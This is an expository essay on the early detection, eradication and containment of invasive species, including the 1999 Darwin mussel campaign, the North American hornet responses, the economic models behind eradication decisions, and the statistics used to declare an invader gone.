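A rapid response starts when someone notices an unfamiliar organism and reports it. Specialists identify the species and then survey the area to find out how far it has spread, which managers call delimitation. Officials stop people from moving anything that might carry the invader, and find the legal powers and money to act. Crews treat every infested site and keep checking for survivors. These stages overlap because the invader can go on spreading while managers wait for a complete survey.

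### The black-striped mussel in Darwin

In 1999 the northern Australian city of Darwin went through all these stages in less than a month. The black-striped mussel, a shellfish about 2 cm long from the tropical western Atlantic, grows in thick mats that clog pipes and boat engines. It matures in four weeks and can produce 50,000 offspring, according to the Northern Territory Government's *Aquatic pest eradications*. Divers who surveyed Darwin's Cullen Bay Marina in September 1998 found none. When divers returned on 27 March 1999, they found up to 10,000 per square metre, and mussels covered almost every hull, rope and pylon in the 12.5-hectare marina.

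Ferguson (2000) describes what followed day by day in *The Effectiveness of Australia's Response to the Black Striped Mussel Incursion*. A museum curator alerted the territory's fisheries department on 29 March. The territory had no plan for marine pests and no law that clearly covered them. Within two days, ministers had approved spending with no fixed limit and amended the fisheries law so that officials could close the marinas. They ran the response as they would for a cyclone, with a senior police officer in charge and two meetings a day.

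Officials shut Cullen Bay's lock gates on 31 March. Crews poured three tonnes of chlorine solution into the lock to kill any drifting larvae. Up to 28 divers searched wharves, buoys, oil rigs and the naval base. They found mussels in two other marinas, which also had lock gates, but nowhere else in the harbour.

It was harder to work out which boats might be carrying mussels. The September survey had found none in Cullen Bay, so staff reasoned that the mussels could not have been breeding there before 1 October, and treated every boat that had been there since that date as high risk. They initially listed 420 vessels across the three marinas, of which 197 had already left. Police and quarantine officers built a database to trace them. Inspectors in other states checked the listed boats that arrived there and found no mussels.

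Many mussels survived the chlorine, but copper sulphate killed all those in one of the smaller marinas, so crews used it in all three. On 12 April, with no live mussels at the monitoring points, officials began letting cleaned boats out of Cullen Bay. Within days, live mussels turned up on boats that had left. Officials closed the marina again, and staff opened hundreds of thousands of shells and found two live mussels and two that had just died. Poorly mixed water or thick clusters of shells may have protected them. Crews treated those spots again. All three marinas reopened on 23 April, and divers kept checking them.

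The campaign cost the territory more than A$2.2 million, and crews removed four tonnes of dead fish from Cullen Bay. The Northern Territory Government calls the campaign the world's first eradication of an established marine pest. According to NIMPIS, Australia's marine pest database, boats have since brought the mussel back to Darwin several times, so the city still depends on inspections.

Darwin also had some luck, because a population in open water would have been far harder to enclose and poison. Wells (2019), in *Environmental Emergency*, asks why the mussel had not already spread into the harbour, and points out that it naturally lives in water with little salt. Heavy rain had made the marina less salty, and the much saltier water outside may have killed larvae whenever the lock opened, which would have partly contained the mussel before anyone shut the gates.

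### Which methods find invaders first

A site search found the Darwin mussel, but people had apparently seen it in Cullen Bay earlier without realising what it was. Ferguson reports that a workshop held after the eradication named extensive surveys and a public that knows what to report as the most effective ways to detect marine pests.

Searches can reveal species that nobody was looking for, if the searchers recognise them. But a species can spread unnoticed between visits. In Darwin, the mussel went from undetected to covering the marina within six months.

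Traps keep working between visits, but they catch only species that respond to the bait and pass nearby. They suit insects with a known sex pheromone, which partly explains why Tobin and colleagues found much better odds of eradicating insects that are easy to detect. Traps are less useful for a species that arrives somewhere nobody expected.

Members of the public cover far more ground and have made several important hornet finds in North America. In 2023, a beekeeper near Savannah, Georgia, reported the yellow-legged hornet, the first record of it living wild in the United States. Clemson University's *Clemson officials find, destroy yellow-legged hornet nests in Beaufort County* describes how another beekeeper's video led inspectors to the first large nests in South Carolina. In December 2025, a third beekeeper's report led to a nest in York County, on the state's northern border, according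 to the Tega Cay Sun's *Invasive Yellow-Legged Hornet Nest Discovered in York County, First Outside SC Lowcountry* (2025).

These cases don't show that people detect hornets better than traps do. Inspectors put traps near earlier finds and honeybee colonies, according to Clemson University, and South Carolina had concentrated its work on the coast. Beekeepers are also unusually well placed to see hornets, which hover outside hives to catch bees, whereas few people would notice a beetle under bark.

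Environmental DNA is genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil or air. Technicians can detect a species by testing a water sample for its DNA, which helps when the animals hide or are still scarce. French researchers showed in 2008 that they could detect American bullfrogs in ponds this way, and in a later comparison, DNA tests detected traces of the frog in many more ponds than people had found it in by looking and listening. But DNA can drift from elsewhere or come from dead animals, so it would have been little help in finding the last live mussels in Darwin among so many dead ones.

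Researchers do not appear to have tested all four methods on the same new arrivals. A sensible programme would use traps or searches at ports and other likely entry points, and rely on the public elsewhere. Somebody has to identify what people send in, and most reports of a rare invader will be mistaken.

### How many traps are worth paying for

More traps cost more every year, but they find infestations while these are smaller and cheaper to remove. Suppose managers scatter traps at random, with d traps per square kilometre. An infestation covers a square kilometres, and a trap inside it has a probability y of catching the pest during the year. The chance that at least one trap detects the infestation that year is then roughly:

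detection probability = 1 − e^(−d × a × y)

With one trap per square kilometre and y at 0.6, the chance of detecting an infestation within a year is 6% if it covers 0.1 km², 45% if it covers 1 km², and 95% if it covers 5 km². Sparse traps therefore usually detect infestations only once they are large.

The table applies this formula to an imaginary port region of 100 km². One infestation arrives every ten years, covers 0.1 km² in its first year and doubles in area every year until a trap detects it. Each trap costs $400 a year, and eradication costs $1 million per square kilometre and always works.

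| Traps | Average area when found | Trapping cost per year | Eradication cost per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 km² | $20,000 | $248,000 | $268,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 km² | $40,000 | $127,000 | $167,000 |
| 200 | 0.7 km² | $80,000 | $67,000 | $147,000 |
| 400 | 0.4 km² | $160,000 | $37,000 | $197,000 |

Total costs are lowest with a little under 200 traps, because each trap beyond that costs more than it saves. If infestations arrived more often or cost more to remove, the best number of traps would rise.

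Epanchin-Niell, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Designing cost-efficient surveillance strategies for early detection of invasive species*, used the same detection formula in a much more detailed model of wood-boring insects and bark beetles reaching New Zealand. They assumed that a new species establishes about once every 15 years and that a trap has a 60% chance of detecting a population around it. They also included damage to plantations and city trees, and the possibility that eradication would fail. They estimated the chance of successful eradication from 34 past programmes against wood-boring insects, 13 of which succeeded.

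The best plan would use about 10,000 traps a year for 30 years in the riskiest parts of four port regions. It would cost US$54 million after discounting future spending to present value. Expected costs and damage, including the cost of the traps, would fall from US$776 million to US$476 million, a saving of 39%. There would be about 23 traps per square kilometre, enough to give a ten-hectare infestation about a 75% chance of being detected within a year.

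Most of the benefit comes from the first traps. A thousand traps, placed where they do the most good, would save US$227 million, about three-quarters of the maximum saving, using a tenth of the traps needed to achieve it. Even 50 would save US$69 million, so an agency that can't afford the ideal programme would still gain a lot from a small one.

The best trapping plan puts traps most densely in Tauranga, even though more pests are likely to arrive in Auckland. This is because Tauranga's port region is much smaller and the expected damage per square kilometre is higher. Berec, Kean and colleagues (2015), in *Designing efficient surveys*, found that moving traps makes detection more efficient when the traps are sparse relative to the size of the infestations they are meant to find.

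Many of the numbers in the New Zealand model are guesses. Epanchin-Niell and colleagues varied them one at a time, and trapping was worthwhile in every case, although the best number of traps changed considerably with the discount rate. The model also assumes that, without traps, an infestation goes unnoticed for a fixed number of years. If foresters or the public would find it sooner, traps would save less.

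### Two hornets in North America

The United States has recently responded to two hornets from Asia that kill honeybees. The northern giant hornet, the world's largest, appeared in Washington State in December 2019, when a resident near the Canadian border found a dead one. State entomologists caught live hornets, attached radio tags and followed them to their nests. Crews destroyed one nest in 2020 and three in 2021, all in the same county. State and federal agencies declared the hornet eradicated in December 2024, after three years without a confirmed sighting.

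The response to the yellow-legged hornet has been less successful. A queen starts a small "embryo" nest alone in spring. Her workers enlarge it into a primary nest, and in summer the colony often moves to a larger secondary nest, sometimes high in a tree. Secondary nests matter most because they produce the next year's queens in autumn. Destroying an embryo nest in April stops a colony before it can produce new queens.

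The table shows the nests that Georgia's crews have found, as reported in the Georgia Department of Agriculture's *Yellow Legged Ledger Issue 44* (2026) and *Yellow Legged Ledger Issue 48* (2026). It leaves out one nest from 2025 that crews found in 2026.

| Year | Embryo | Primary | Secondary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2024 | 4 | 3 | 40 | 47 |
| 2025 | 4 | 5 | 53 | 62 |
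| 2026, to 29 July | 33 | 12 | 9 | 54 |

The high count for 2026 is partly good news because crews found 33 embryo nests, compared with eight in the previous two years combined, so they were reaching many colonies much earlier. Better searching in spring should leave fewer large nests in autumn, but it is not clear that it did. Georgia's crews found another 33 nests and 1,310 hornets in September, according to WSB-TV's *Yellow-legged hornets still active, state warns* (2026). That report doesn't give the types of nest, so these figures don't show whether the population is shrinking.

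South Carolina's figures are more worrying. Its crews found 16 nests in 2024 and had destroyed roughly 500 in 2026 by early September (Hansen, 2026, *Georgia and South Carolina are working to eradicate an invasive, bee-eating hornet*). Some of that increase comes from searching harder. By April the state and its partners had set 4,279 traps and removed 172 embryo nests on the coast (Clemson University, 2026, *Clemson officials urge South Carolina public to stay vigilant*). Without those embryo nests, the 2026 count is still about 330, some 20 times the 2024 total, so it seems unlikely that better searching explains the whole increase.

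Finding each nest takes skill. Hansen describes a tracker who catches a hornet, marks it with paint, releases it and times its return, because a short absence suggests that the nest is close. Removing a nest can cost up to $3,000. At that price, removing 500 nests would cost $1.5 million, excluding traps and searches.

Delimitation, or finding out how far the hornets have spread, is now the bigger problem. The York County nest was far from the coastal infestation, and Hansen also reports sightings in North Carolina. Crews could destroy every known nest and still fail if queens are founding colonies where nobody is searching. In Washington, all the known nests were in one county, but the two hornets differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the smaller range decided the outcome.

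### European deadlines and American powers

The European Union's regulation on invasive species makes rapid response a legal duty. Member countries must run a surveillance system and notify the European Commission without delay when they detect a listed species that is new to their territory. They then have three months to begin eradication, or two months to decide against it. They can decide against it only for certain reasons, such as a lack of workable methods or costs out of proportion to the benefits.

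European governments have three months to start work, in which time the Darwin mussel could have gone through about three generations. This duty applies only to listed species, and the mussel was on no Australian pest list when divers found it. Countries may still take emergency measures against unlisted species.

Spain's eradication of the American bullfrog is one of the system's successes. Sandra M.G. (2026) reports in *España erradica la rana toro invasora* that the frog appeared in the Ebro Delta in 2018 and that a campaign in 2023 completed its eradication, after years of monitoring and control. The deadlines concern when a country starts eradication, and finishing took Spain about five years.

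The EU's 60% success rate for rapid eradications includes partial and temporary successes, so the rate of lasting eradication is presumably lower. The duty to eradicate rapidly also came too late for some species, such as the yellow-legged hornet, which had been in France for about 12 years when the EU listed it in 2016. Sandra M.G. names the hornet among the invaders of greatest concern in Spain.

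The United States has no comparable general deadline. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 allows the Department of Agriculture to quarantine areas, restrict the movement of goods and order the treatment of plant pests. In 2016 the Department of the Interior published a national framework for early detection and rapid response, which sets out the stages and proposes ways to coordinate and fund them. The framework does not require any agency to eradicate a new invader. States do much of the work, often with federal money and staff. South Carolina's hornet team relies on federal funding, while Georgia's receives both federal and state money.

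This arrangement worked against the northern giant hornet but has not stopped the yellow-legged hornet from spreading. An EU-style deadline might not have changed that, because Georgia began trapping within weeks of the first report in August 2023. There appears to be no American count of rapid eradications to compare with the EU's, so it is hard to tell whether a legal duty to act leads to more eradications.

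## The economics of acting early, containing or living with an invader

European governments may decline to eradicate a listed species if the cost would be out of proportion to the benefits. To judge that, they have to compare money spent now with damage that could last for decades, and with the cost of containing the invader or living with it.

### The invasion curve and its ratios

The best-known summary of these choices is the invasion curve, an S-shaped line showing how much land an invader occupies over time. The area stays small at first, grows quickly, then levels off as the invader fills its potential range. The *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), from the Australian state of Victoria, splits the curve into four stages and gives a return for each dollar spent: $100 for prevention, $25 for eradication, $5 to $10 for containment, and $1 to $5 for protecting particular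 farms or habitats, the only option left once the invader is everywhere.

The framework cites no source for these four ratios, and two studies cited nearby give them only limited support. In a model of weeds in the grain industry, attacking highly invasive weeds while they were scarce brought the greatest benefits, which fits the direction of the ratios but not their size. The other study estimated that biological control of weeds in Australia (releasing their natural enemies) had returned about $23 per dollar since 1903. Managers mostly use biological control on widespread weeds, for which the framework's ratio is at most five to one. The Victorian Government acknowledges this exception, but the return is large enough to nearly match the ratio for eradication.

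The curve is older than the ratios. The undated *Victorian Pest Plant Prioritisation Process*, a method for ranking weeds that probably predates the framework, has a similar curve without any returns, adapted from ecological work of the early 1990s. Canada's Invasive Species Centre later copied the Victorian version in *Invasive species and stages of management*, crediting the Victorian Government. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, copied it too and credits the Canadian centre, so the agreement between these sources adds no independent evidence.

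Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, object to some of the curve's hidden assumptions. The curve implies that damage rises in proportion to the invader's numbers, but there is no simple relation between the number of wild dogs and how many livestock they kill. It also implies that protecting a few valuable places is cheaper than suppressing the whole population. That may be wrong for animals that range widely or plants whose seeds blow in from far away, because they keep reinvading the protected places. For such species, Fleming and colleagues suggest that suppressing the population across a region before containing it could give a better return, although nobody has tested this properly.

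The ratio for prevention also depends heavily on which species managers keep out. Olson and Roy (2003), in *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion*, cite an estimate that 80 to 95% of introduced species never establish. The Victorian weed-ranking method cites an estimate that about one in ten naturalised plants becomes a serious weed. If one arrival in ten establishes and one in ten of those does serious harm, only one arrival in 100 is a problem. Suppose each harmful invader would cost $20 million in total. Keeping out a random arrival is then worth $200,000 on average, while removing a random established species is worth $2 million. Prevention can still give the better return if one inspection stops many species cheaply.

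### When an attempt is worth its cost

The simplest decision rule needs four numbers. An attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p. Success ends damage of D a year, and failure changes nothing. Future savings count for less than money today, so economists discount them at a yearly rate r. Ending the damage for good is worth:

D/(1 + r) + D/(1 + r)² + D/(1 + r)³ + … = D/r

The attempt succeeds only some of the time, so its expected benefit is pD/r. Managers should try when:

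C < pD/r

If the damage is $1 million a year and the discount rate is 5%, ending it is worth $20 million. A 67% chance of success justifies spending up to $13.4 million, and a 32.5% chance justifies up to $6.5 million. Those are roughly the success rates that Pluess and colleagues found below and above 4,905 hectares. A manager who lets an infestation grow past that size could therefore lose half the justification for an attempt just as the larger area makes it more expensive. (The rates are averages over many species, so they are only a starting point for any one infestation.)

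The choice of discount rate matters as much as the odds.

| Discount rate | Value of ending $1 million of damage a year | Most worth paying at 67% | Most worth paying at 32.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $33.3 million | $22.3 million | $10.8 million |
| 5% | $20 million | $13.4 million | $6.5 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |

The rule also shows why no single benefit-cost ratio can describe eradication. If the expected benefit is $13.4 million, it is worth attempting eradication at a cost of $536,000, which returns 25 to one, or at $5 million, which returns 2.7 to one.

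Slow programmes are worth less. If a weed's seed bank delays the end of the damage by ten years, the $13.4 million falls to about $8.2 million.

Money already spent should not affect the decision to continue. Suppose a campaign has spent $12 million and needs another $8 million. If the chance of success is still 67%, managers should continue, even though the $20 million total is more than they should have agreed to at the start. If new finds of the invader have cut the chance to 32.5%, they should stop. Hester and Bland (2024), in *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*, warn that managers who have invested heavily are often reluctant to stop.

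D/r overstates the value of eradication if managers could live with the invader for less. In *Controlling Established Invaders*, Epanchin-Niell and Hastings (2010) reviewed models of established invaders and concluded that the best objective counts control costs and damage together. If spending $200,000 a year on control would cut annual damage from $1 million to $300,000, living with the invader would cost $500,000 a year. A 67% chance of eradication would then justify spending no more than $6.7 million. Managers rarely know all these numbers, which Epanchin-Niell and Hastings identify as a major difficulty.

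### Growing damage and the price of waiting

A new invader usually does little harm at first, so using this year's damage for D badly undervalues eradication. Suppose damage is $100,000 in the first year, rises by 20% a year until it reaches $1 million, and then stays there. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of that damage is about $13.7 million. If damage were assumed to stay at $100,000 a year, the figure would be only $2 million. With a 67% chance of success, a manager using the higher figure would pay up to $9.2 million for eradication, while one using the lower figure would pay up to $1.3 million.

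Even an attempt that passes the test may be better made later. For example, an invader might have stopped spreading and do $1 million of damage a year, while an eradication attempt would cost $5 million and have a 67% chance of success. Waiting a year would add $670,000 in expected damage but save $250,000 in interest at 5%, a net loss of about $420,000. That loss could be reasonable if the year is used to test a better poison.

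Delay can cost far more when the invader is still spreading. If waiting doubles the cost of eradication to $10 million and cuts the chance of success to 32.5%, the attempt is no longer worth making, because it justifies spending only $6.5 million. Managers then lose an expected gain of $8.4 million. Few infestations worsen that abruptly, but one caused by an insect spreading at 10 km a year could.

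Managers often wait for reasons that have little to do with these calculations. Ahmed and colleagues (2021) point out that when nobody has estimated the damage, people tend to treat the cost of inaction as zero. The agency that would pay for early action often isn't the one that would suffer the damage, so it has to justify the spending to people who see no problem yet. Hester and Bland describe a proposal to make importers and shipowners buy insurance against the pests they might bring in. The premiums would fund the response and would be higher for riskier cargo.

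### Repeat invasion

If the invader can come back, eradication buys only a temporary break. Let q be the chance each year that it returns to a cleared area and does the same damage as before. The rule becomes:

C < pD/(r + q)

If the invader has a 10% chance of returning each year, the most worth spending on an eradication falls from $13.4 million to about $4.5 million. The limit is still about $4.5 million if managers plan to repeat the eradication after each return, because they then have to count the cost of the repeats.

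Prevention and eradication can therefore make each other more valuable. Cutting the chance of return from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling on worthwhile eradication spending to $6.7 million, so a $6 million attempt becomes worthwhile only if managers also pay for better biosecurity. This matters most for invaders that often return, as rats do on islands. But if managers can remove each new arrival cheaply, they have less reason to pay to keep every one out. *On Prevention and Control of an Uncertain Biological Invasion* (Olson and Roy, 2005) models introductions that recur at random and examines when the best policy uses prevention alone or control alone. That depends on how fast the invading population grows, how large it already is and how often new invaders arrive.

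### Why containment gets relatively cheaper

Managers have to clear the whole infested area to eradicate an invader, but to contain it they mainly have to work along the edge. The edge of a circular infestation grows only as the square root of its area, while Robertson and colleagues' figures imply that removal costs rise much faster.

The table below compares eradication with containment for a hypothetical invader. The cost of eradication is $1 million for 10 km² and rises with area as it did for mammals. Containment costs $10,000 a year for each kilometre of edge, forever, which at a 5% discount rate is equivalent to paying $200,000 per kilometre now.

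| Infested area | Length of edge | Cost of eradication | Cost of permanent containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 3.5 km | $0.14 million | $0.7 million |
| 100 km² | 35 km | $7.1 million | $7.1 million |
| 10,000 km² | 354 km | $355 million | $71 million |

Eradicating an invader from 1 km² is cheaper than containing it and ends the damage. At 10,000 km², containment costs a fifth as much as eradication, but the invader keeps doing damage inside the containment line. Between those sizes, the choice depends on that damage and on how likely each method is to fail. Containment can fail in any year, and an invader that jumps long distances may cross the line however well crews patrol it.

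Geography can change these figures a lot. Epanchin-Niell and Wilen (2012), in *Optimal spatial control of biological invasions*, built a two-dimensional model of spread and found that shortening the exposed edge of an infestation can be worthwhile because it permanently lowers the cost of containment. Managers can shorten the edge by removing part of the infestation or by using a coast or mountain range as part of the boundary. Even letting the invader spread a little further can be worthwhile if it then meets a natural barrier. The long campaign to push the screwworm south to the narrow Darién Gap also relied on a shorter edge being cheaper to contain.

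### What the bioeconomic models find optimal

Bioeconomic models combine an invader's growth with the costs of damage and control to find the cheapest policy over time. In *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, Sharov and Liebhold (1998) let managers choose the speed of the invasion front, which is positive when the invader advances and negative when managers push it back towards eradication. They found that there can be two locally best speeds, one for eradication and one for slowing the spread, with worse options between them. For instance, pushing the front back slowly might cost a lot each year and take too long to finish.

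The best policy changes from eradication to slowing the spread, and finally to doing nothing, as the occupied area grows, the damage per hectare falls, or the discount rate rises. Stopping the spread completely was the best policy only where a natural barrier helped.

Olson and Roy's model tracks only the invasion's total size. Each year managers remove some of it, and the rest does damage and grows. In this model, faster growth strengthens the case for eradication. Fishery economists reach the opposite conclusion about fish, because a fast-growing stock is worth keeping.

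Suppose, for example, that removal costs $1,000 per hectare at any density, and each infested hectare becomes two by next year. Removing both then would cost $2,000, or about $1,900 in today's money, on top of a year's damage. So if managers are ever going to remove the infestation, they should do it now. The same is true if growth is random but has the same average, as when one infested hectare has an even chance of staying at one or growing to three. Olson and Roy studied random growth in a separate 2002 paper, again assuming that costs don't depend on the size of the invasion.

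The last few animals can be by far the most expensive to remove, as on Raoul Island. Olson and Roy found that where this effect is strong, it can be cheapest to let a small population grow and cull it once it is large, perhaps repeatedly. I would not use this finding to argue against rapid response to most new arrivals.

A newly arrived population is often clustered in one place, whereas the survivors of a long cull are scattered and wary, so the survivors can be much harder to find even when the two populations are the same size. The model also leaves out geography, fixed costs and reinvasion.

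For weeds, Hester and Bland describe a "Switching Point Tool" that applies this kind of model. It adds the costs of control to the remaining damage and calculates the infestation size beyond which managers should stop aiming for eradication.

### Slowing the spongy moth

The longest test of containment concerns the spongy moth, an insect from Europe and Asia whose caterpillars strip the leaves from trees. People accidentally released it near Boston in the late 1860s. Early attempts at eradication failed (Sharov, Leonard and colleagues, 2002), and so did an effort from 1923 to 1941 to stop the moth at a barrier zone along the Hudson River valley.

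The current US programme, Slow the Spread, aims only to slow the moth's advance. The moth spreads partly through people carrying its egg masses on vehicles and firewood, which starts new colonies ahead of the main population. Crews use grids of pheromone traps near the front to find these colonies, then treat them before they grow and merge. The programme has cut the moth's rate of spread by more than half.

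Slowing an invader can be worth a lot even if it will eventually arrive anyway. Suppose a front advances 20 km a year, and each extra kilometre brings $50,000 of damage a year. If crews hold it to 10 km this year, it will be 10 km behind where it would have been in every later year, which saves $500,000 a year until the invader runs out of new forest. At a 5% discount rate, the year's work is worth about $9.1 million if 50 years of spread remain, but $3.9 million if only ten do. Slowing the spread is therefore worth most while most of the potential range is uninvaded, which is also why Sharov and Liebhold's model ends with doing nothing once little of that range is left.

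Containment requires early detection as well as a large area left to protect. Hester and Bland describe how North American authorities fighting the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, moved from eradication to containment, then to treating outlying populations and finally to biological control. The beetle attacks the tops of tall trees first, so crews find infestations late. By contrast, a sensitive trap lets crews find spongy moth colonies while they are still small.

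### What InvaCost shows about spending and delay

*Invasive species prevention 'could save trillions'* (Caruana, 2022) describes a 2022 study of InvaCost, a database of the recorded costs of invasive species worldwide. The study found that invaders had caused damage worth at least ten times what people had spent on preventing or controlling them. Most of the recorded management spending, $73 billion, went on control or eradication after the invader had arrived, and only about $2.8 billion went on prevention. The study also estimated that management began an average of 11 years after the first reports of damage, and that these delays had added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions.

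These figures are reasonable evidence that governments act late, but they don't show what another dollar of prevention would return. Even if damage is ten times spending, it doesn't follow that each extra dollar would prevent ten dollars of damage, because some damage may be impossible to prevent at any reasonable price. The gap between spending on prevention and spending on later control may also be smaller than it looks. A port inspection guards against many species at once, so its cost is harder to assign to any one of them than the cost of spraying a particular weed.

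The estimated cost of delay depends on a model of what would have happened if management had begun at once, which nobody observed. Eradication sometimes fails even when it starts early. Recorded costs also probably overrepresent the worst invaders, since few people study the costs of harmless ones.

Critics add that such totals leave out benefits. Million Trees' *a cornerstone of invasion biology crumbles* (2022), a post on an advocacy blog, objects that an earlier, widely cited list of American costs omits the benefits of invaders, such as mussels that filter lake water and feed waterfowl, and cats that kill rats. The blog is a weak source on the size of these benefits, but it is right that they should be counted, because D in the decision rule should be net damage. If an invader does $1 million of harm a year and $400,000 of good, a 67% chance of eradication justifies spending about $8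 million instead of $13.4 million. Leaving out damage that is hard to price, such as the loss of a native bird, makes the justified spending look too low.

### When doing nothing is the better choice

Letting a species spread may be the best policy if controlling it would cost more than the damage prevented, according to Choices (2006), an agricultural economics magazine. At a 5% discount rate, eradicating an invader that will never do more than $50,000 of damage a year is worth at most $1 million, even if success is certain. Doing nothing may also make sense when a species has almost filled its range, returns as fast as crews remove it, or seems likely to die out unaided, as the coypus near Slough did.

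An agency with a fixed budget may also have to leave alone an invader that passes the test. Suppose it has $5 million and could spend it all on one large infestation, for an expected benefit of $13.4 million. It could instead attack ten small infestations at $500,000 each. With an 87% chance of success and $200,000 of yearly damage at stake in each, their combined expected benefit would be about $35 million, so the agency should fund the ten small attempts.

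Managers who leave an invader alone can still limit the damage it does. In the Seychelles, rat control had failed to reduce the threat to a rare black parrot, so conservationists built rat-proof nest boxes, and the birds bred more successfully. Hester and Bland advise managers who choose this course to keep monitoring the invader, because its range may change or a new vaccine or biological control agent may make it worth acting against.

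## How managers decide that an invader is gone

Towards the end of a campaign, crews go for weeks without finding anything. They may have removed the last animal, or a few hard-to-find ones may remain. Rout (2017), in *Declaring Eradication of an Invasive Species*, describes two mistakes managers can then make. If they declare success too early, the survivors breed unseen, and somebody has to pay for the damage and a second campaign. If they carry on too long, they waste money searching for animals that are no longer there.

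### What an empty survey is worth

A survey's detection probability, s, is its chance of finding the invader if it is present. Specialists call this sensitivity when the survey covers the whole area. If s is 40%, one empty survey is weak evidence of absence, because the survey would miss a surviving population 60% of the time. Five surveys in a row would all miss it only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

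To turn this into a probability of absence, managers also need a prior, π, which is the chance that the invader was already gone before the surveys began. A run of n empty surveys can come about in two ways. Either the invader is absent, with probability π, and there is nothing to find, or it is present, with probability 1 − π, and every survey misses it, with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The probability of absence is the share of the total that comes from true absence:

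probability of absence = π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − s)ⁿ]

If π is 0.5 and s is 0.4, five empty surveys give a 93% probability of absence and eight give 98%. More empty surveys raise the probability further, but it never reaches 100%.

The formula assumes that managers know s and that each survey has an independent chance of finding any survivors. The table shows what happens when either assumption is wrong.

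| Empty surveys | s is 0.4, as managers believe | s is really 0.2 | s is 0.4, but there is a 10% chance that any survivors are out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 56% | 61% |
| 3 | 82% | 66% | 77% |
| 5 | 93% | 75% | 85% |
| 8 | 98% | 86% | 90% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

If managers think that s, the chance that one survey detects a surviving invader, is twice its true value, they would declare success after eight surveys, believing they had a one in 60 chance of being wrong. The real chance would be about one in seven. They would need 18 surveys to be 98% sure that the invader is gone.

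If the survivors live where nobody looks, more searching of the same kind will not find them. In the last column, the probability of absence levels off at 91%, even after a thousand surveys. Some radio-tagged squirrels in Thetford forest were similarly out of reach because they never entered a trap. To find such survivors, managers have to search new places or change their method. Cameras and environmental DNA can reveal animals that avoid traps, because the animal doesn't have to touch a device.

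### Choosing the prior

The review *Invasive species eradication* illustrates the importance of the prior with two identical islands where crews poison rats. The bait covers all of one island but leaves large gaps on the other. Searchers then put the same effort into each island and find no rats. Managers should be more confident that the fully baited island is free of rats, because its rats were more likely to be dead before the search began.

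Managers can base the prior on expert opinion, simulations of the killing, or the results of similar campaigns. They can then rearrange the formula to find how sensitive the search must be, over all its surveys combined, to reach a target probability T:

sensitivity needed = (T − π) / [T(1 − π)]

In the worldwide island records, crews removed every rat in about 90% of attempts with a known result, and every mouse in about 75%. If managers use those rates as priors and want to be 95% sure the animals are gone after a search finds none, the search must have had a 53% chance of detecting surviving rats, or an 84% chance of detecting surviving mice. To be 99% sure, they need a 91% chance for rats and 97% for mice.

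A crew that overrates its own work will search too little. If it starts out 95% sure that it killed every invader, it can meet a 95% confidence target without searching at all. Records of other campaigns are a useful check on the crew's estimate, although they probably leave out some failures.

### Working out the chance of detection

To estimate sensitivity across a whole island, specialists start with a single trap or camera. They assume that each animal moves around the centre of a home range, and that a device is less likely to detect it the further away that centre is. If g₀ is the nightly chance of detection for a device right at the centre, and σ measures how widely the animal roams, then at a distance d:

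nightly chance of detection = g₀ × e^(−d²/2σ²)

If a camera has a g₀ of 5% and an animal has a σ of 200 metres, the camera has a 79% chance of detecting the animal over 30 nights when the animal's range is centred on the camera. The chance falls to 60% when the range is centred 200 metres away, 18% at 400 metres and 2% at 600 metres. Cameras more than a kilometre apart would leave gaps where an animal could easily go undetected.

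Specialists then divide a map of the island into cells smaller than a home range and, for each cell, combine the detection chances of all the nearby devices. They also estimate how likely a survivor is to live in each cell, since it will probably favour good habitat. To be cautious, they usually calculate the chance of finding survivors that occupy just one cell.

Suppose an island is half forest and half grassland, and searchers have an 80% chance of finding a survivor in the forest but never visit the grassland. If a survivor is equally likely to be in either habitat, the search's overall sensitivity is 40%. It rises to 64% if the survivor is four times as likely to be in the forest, but falls to 16% if it is four times as likely to be in the grassland. A reliable estimate therefore depends heavily on knowing where the last animals would go, and hunted animals may not stay in the habitat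 they preferred when they were common.

Managers can estimate g₀ and σ from field trials, but for a new detection method they may have only expert opinion. The review therefore recommends entering a range for each value, so that the probability of absence reflects the uncertainty. After each round of searching, the updated probability becomes the prior for the next round.

### Pigs on Santa Cruz Island

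Santa Cruz is a mountainous island of 250 km² off southern California. Farmers brought pigs there in the 1850s, and the pigs' wild descendants destroyed native vegetation and threatened nine rare plants and the endangered island fox. The island's owners, the US National Park Service and a conservation charity called The Nature Conservancy, hired professional hunters from New Zealand to remove the pigs.

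The hunters started in April 2005 and killed 5,036 pigs, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Pig Hunters Complete Work on Santa Cruz Island* (2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed* put the cost at $5 million, or about $1,000 per pig. The last confirmed kill was in 2006. The owners kept monitoring the island and declared success in August 2007.

In *Quantifying eradication success*, Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009) try to make the decision to stop searching less subjective with two possible rules. Under one, managers search until the chance of wrongly declaring eradication falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%. Under the other, they stop when the cost of monitoring plus the expected cost of a false declaration is as low as possible. A fixed limit is easier to explain to the public, but the choice between 5% and 1% is arbitrary. The cost rule avoids that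 choice, but it requires putting a price on damage such as the loss of a rare plant.

The wait on Santa Cruz was too short for any surviving pigs to breed enough to be noticed, so managers had to rely on searches for evidence that none were left. At the 86% annual increase that Bomford and O'Brien cite for feral pigs, a pair alive in August 2006 would have become only about four pigs a year later.

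### Mongooses on Amami-Oshima

The Japanese island of Amami-Oshima is nearly three times the size of Santa Cruz. In 1979 people released about 30 mongooses there to control rats and venomous habu snakes. The mongooses also attacked native animals, including the endangered Amami black rabbit, and by 2000 there were about 10,000 of them.

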